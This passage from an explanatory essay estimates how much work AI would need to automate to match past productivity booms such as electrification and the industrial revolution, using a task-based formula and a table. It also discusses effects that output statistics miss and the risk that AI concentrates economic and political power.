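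Current agents seem to be well below that point. *Organizing Intelligence* cites tests in which teams of language models failed on 41 to 87% of tasks, and others in which adding agents lowered performance on step-by-step planning by 39 to 70%. But copies of a single model can share their complete working notes and don't compete for promotion, so they may eventually coordinate better than people.

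The sudden change at $c = 1$ follows from the chosen formula, which the three researchers call a little ad hoc. They present their results as scenarios rather than forecasts. The distinction is still useful because, if more training with existing methods can improve coordination, a long period of small economic effects could end abruptly. Imas expects the impact to appear in wages before employment or market structure.

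### How much work AI would have to do

American productivity rose about 22% in the 1920s, and electricity was responsible for only part of that. A gain of 11 to 22% is therefore a reasonable target for matching it. With the assumptions of Korinek and colleagues, AI multiplies productivity by roughly

$$\left[1 - 0.6x\left(1-e^{-a/2}\right)\right]^{-2}$$

where $x$ is the share of all labour tasks done with AI and $e^a$ is how many times more productive AI makes each one. The 0.6 is labour's share of income, and the two powers follow from the elasticity of 0.5.

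| Productivity on each task | Share of work for an 11% gain | Share of work for a 22% gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4× | 53% | 98% |
| 1.6× | 42% | 78% |
| 2.2× | 26% | 48% |
| 5× | 15% | 29% |

The first row is close to what trials and leading firms have reported so far. The last row is an estimate from people's conversations with Claude and is far above the field evidence. If AI makes each task only 1.4 times as productive, it would have to do more than half of all work to meet even the lower target. Cognitive work is 62% of the total, so at that rate the higher target could not be met without robots. At 2.2 times, both targets could be met with cognitive work alone.

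The frozen version of the argument looks weak by this measure. If firms used today's AI for every instance of the 14% of tasks it already affects, productivity would rise by less than 3%. The 14% estimate is conservative because it gives assistance half weight and leaves out tasks for which people rarely use Claude. If current models could usefully do half of all work, near the top of the range that researchers have judged feasible, the gain would be about 10%, just short of the lower target. Existing methods with more resources have a better chance of reaching that target. The extreme scenario reaches a gain of 13% by 2030 without AI doing any physical work, but it assumes very fast adoption and much larger savings on each task.

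Matching the industrial revolution is far harder. Mint reports that world output grew by about 0.1% a year before 1700, 0.5% between 1700 and 1820, and 2.8% in the twentieth century. Output per person has risen more than tenfold since 1820. A tenfold rise would require making at least 90% of all work costless if tasks are needed in fixed proportions, or 68% if $\sigma$ is 0.5. Making all cognitive work free would multiply output by at most 2.7 in the first case and 7 in the second. On these assumptions, existing methods would also have to automate much of the work done by builders, carers, drivers and cooks.

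These calculations use a fixed list of tasks, which may make AI's potential look too small. Much of what people gained after 1820 came from things that hadn't existed before, such as railways and antibiotics, and nobody could have predicted those gains from a list of existing tasks, such as a weaver's. An AI that made important discoveries could greatly raise living standards even if it did only a small share of existing work. But putting discoveries to use still requires factories, trials and customers, so bottleneck tasks would slow these gains too.

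### Changes that output doesn't measure

A technology can also transform society without changing these numbers much. When a Chinese police department buys face recognition, the purchase adds to output, but the resulting fear of protesting and loss of privacy are not subtracted. The spending is tiny relative to the national economy, but the political effect may be large. Output also leaves out benefits, such as most of the value of free services at home.

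The distribution of the gains affects power as well as income. In the extreme scenario of *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, transfers could in principle leave everyone better off, but whether they would happen depends on who controls the government. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) examines an unlikely but severe outcome in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy in very few hands and breaks democratic institutions. Governments have usually needed workers to produce, pay taxes and serve in armies, which gave ordinary people some bargaining power. If machines could do most of that, output might grow faster than ever while most people lost their means of claiming a share of it.
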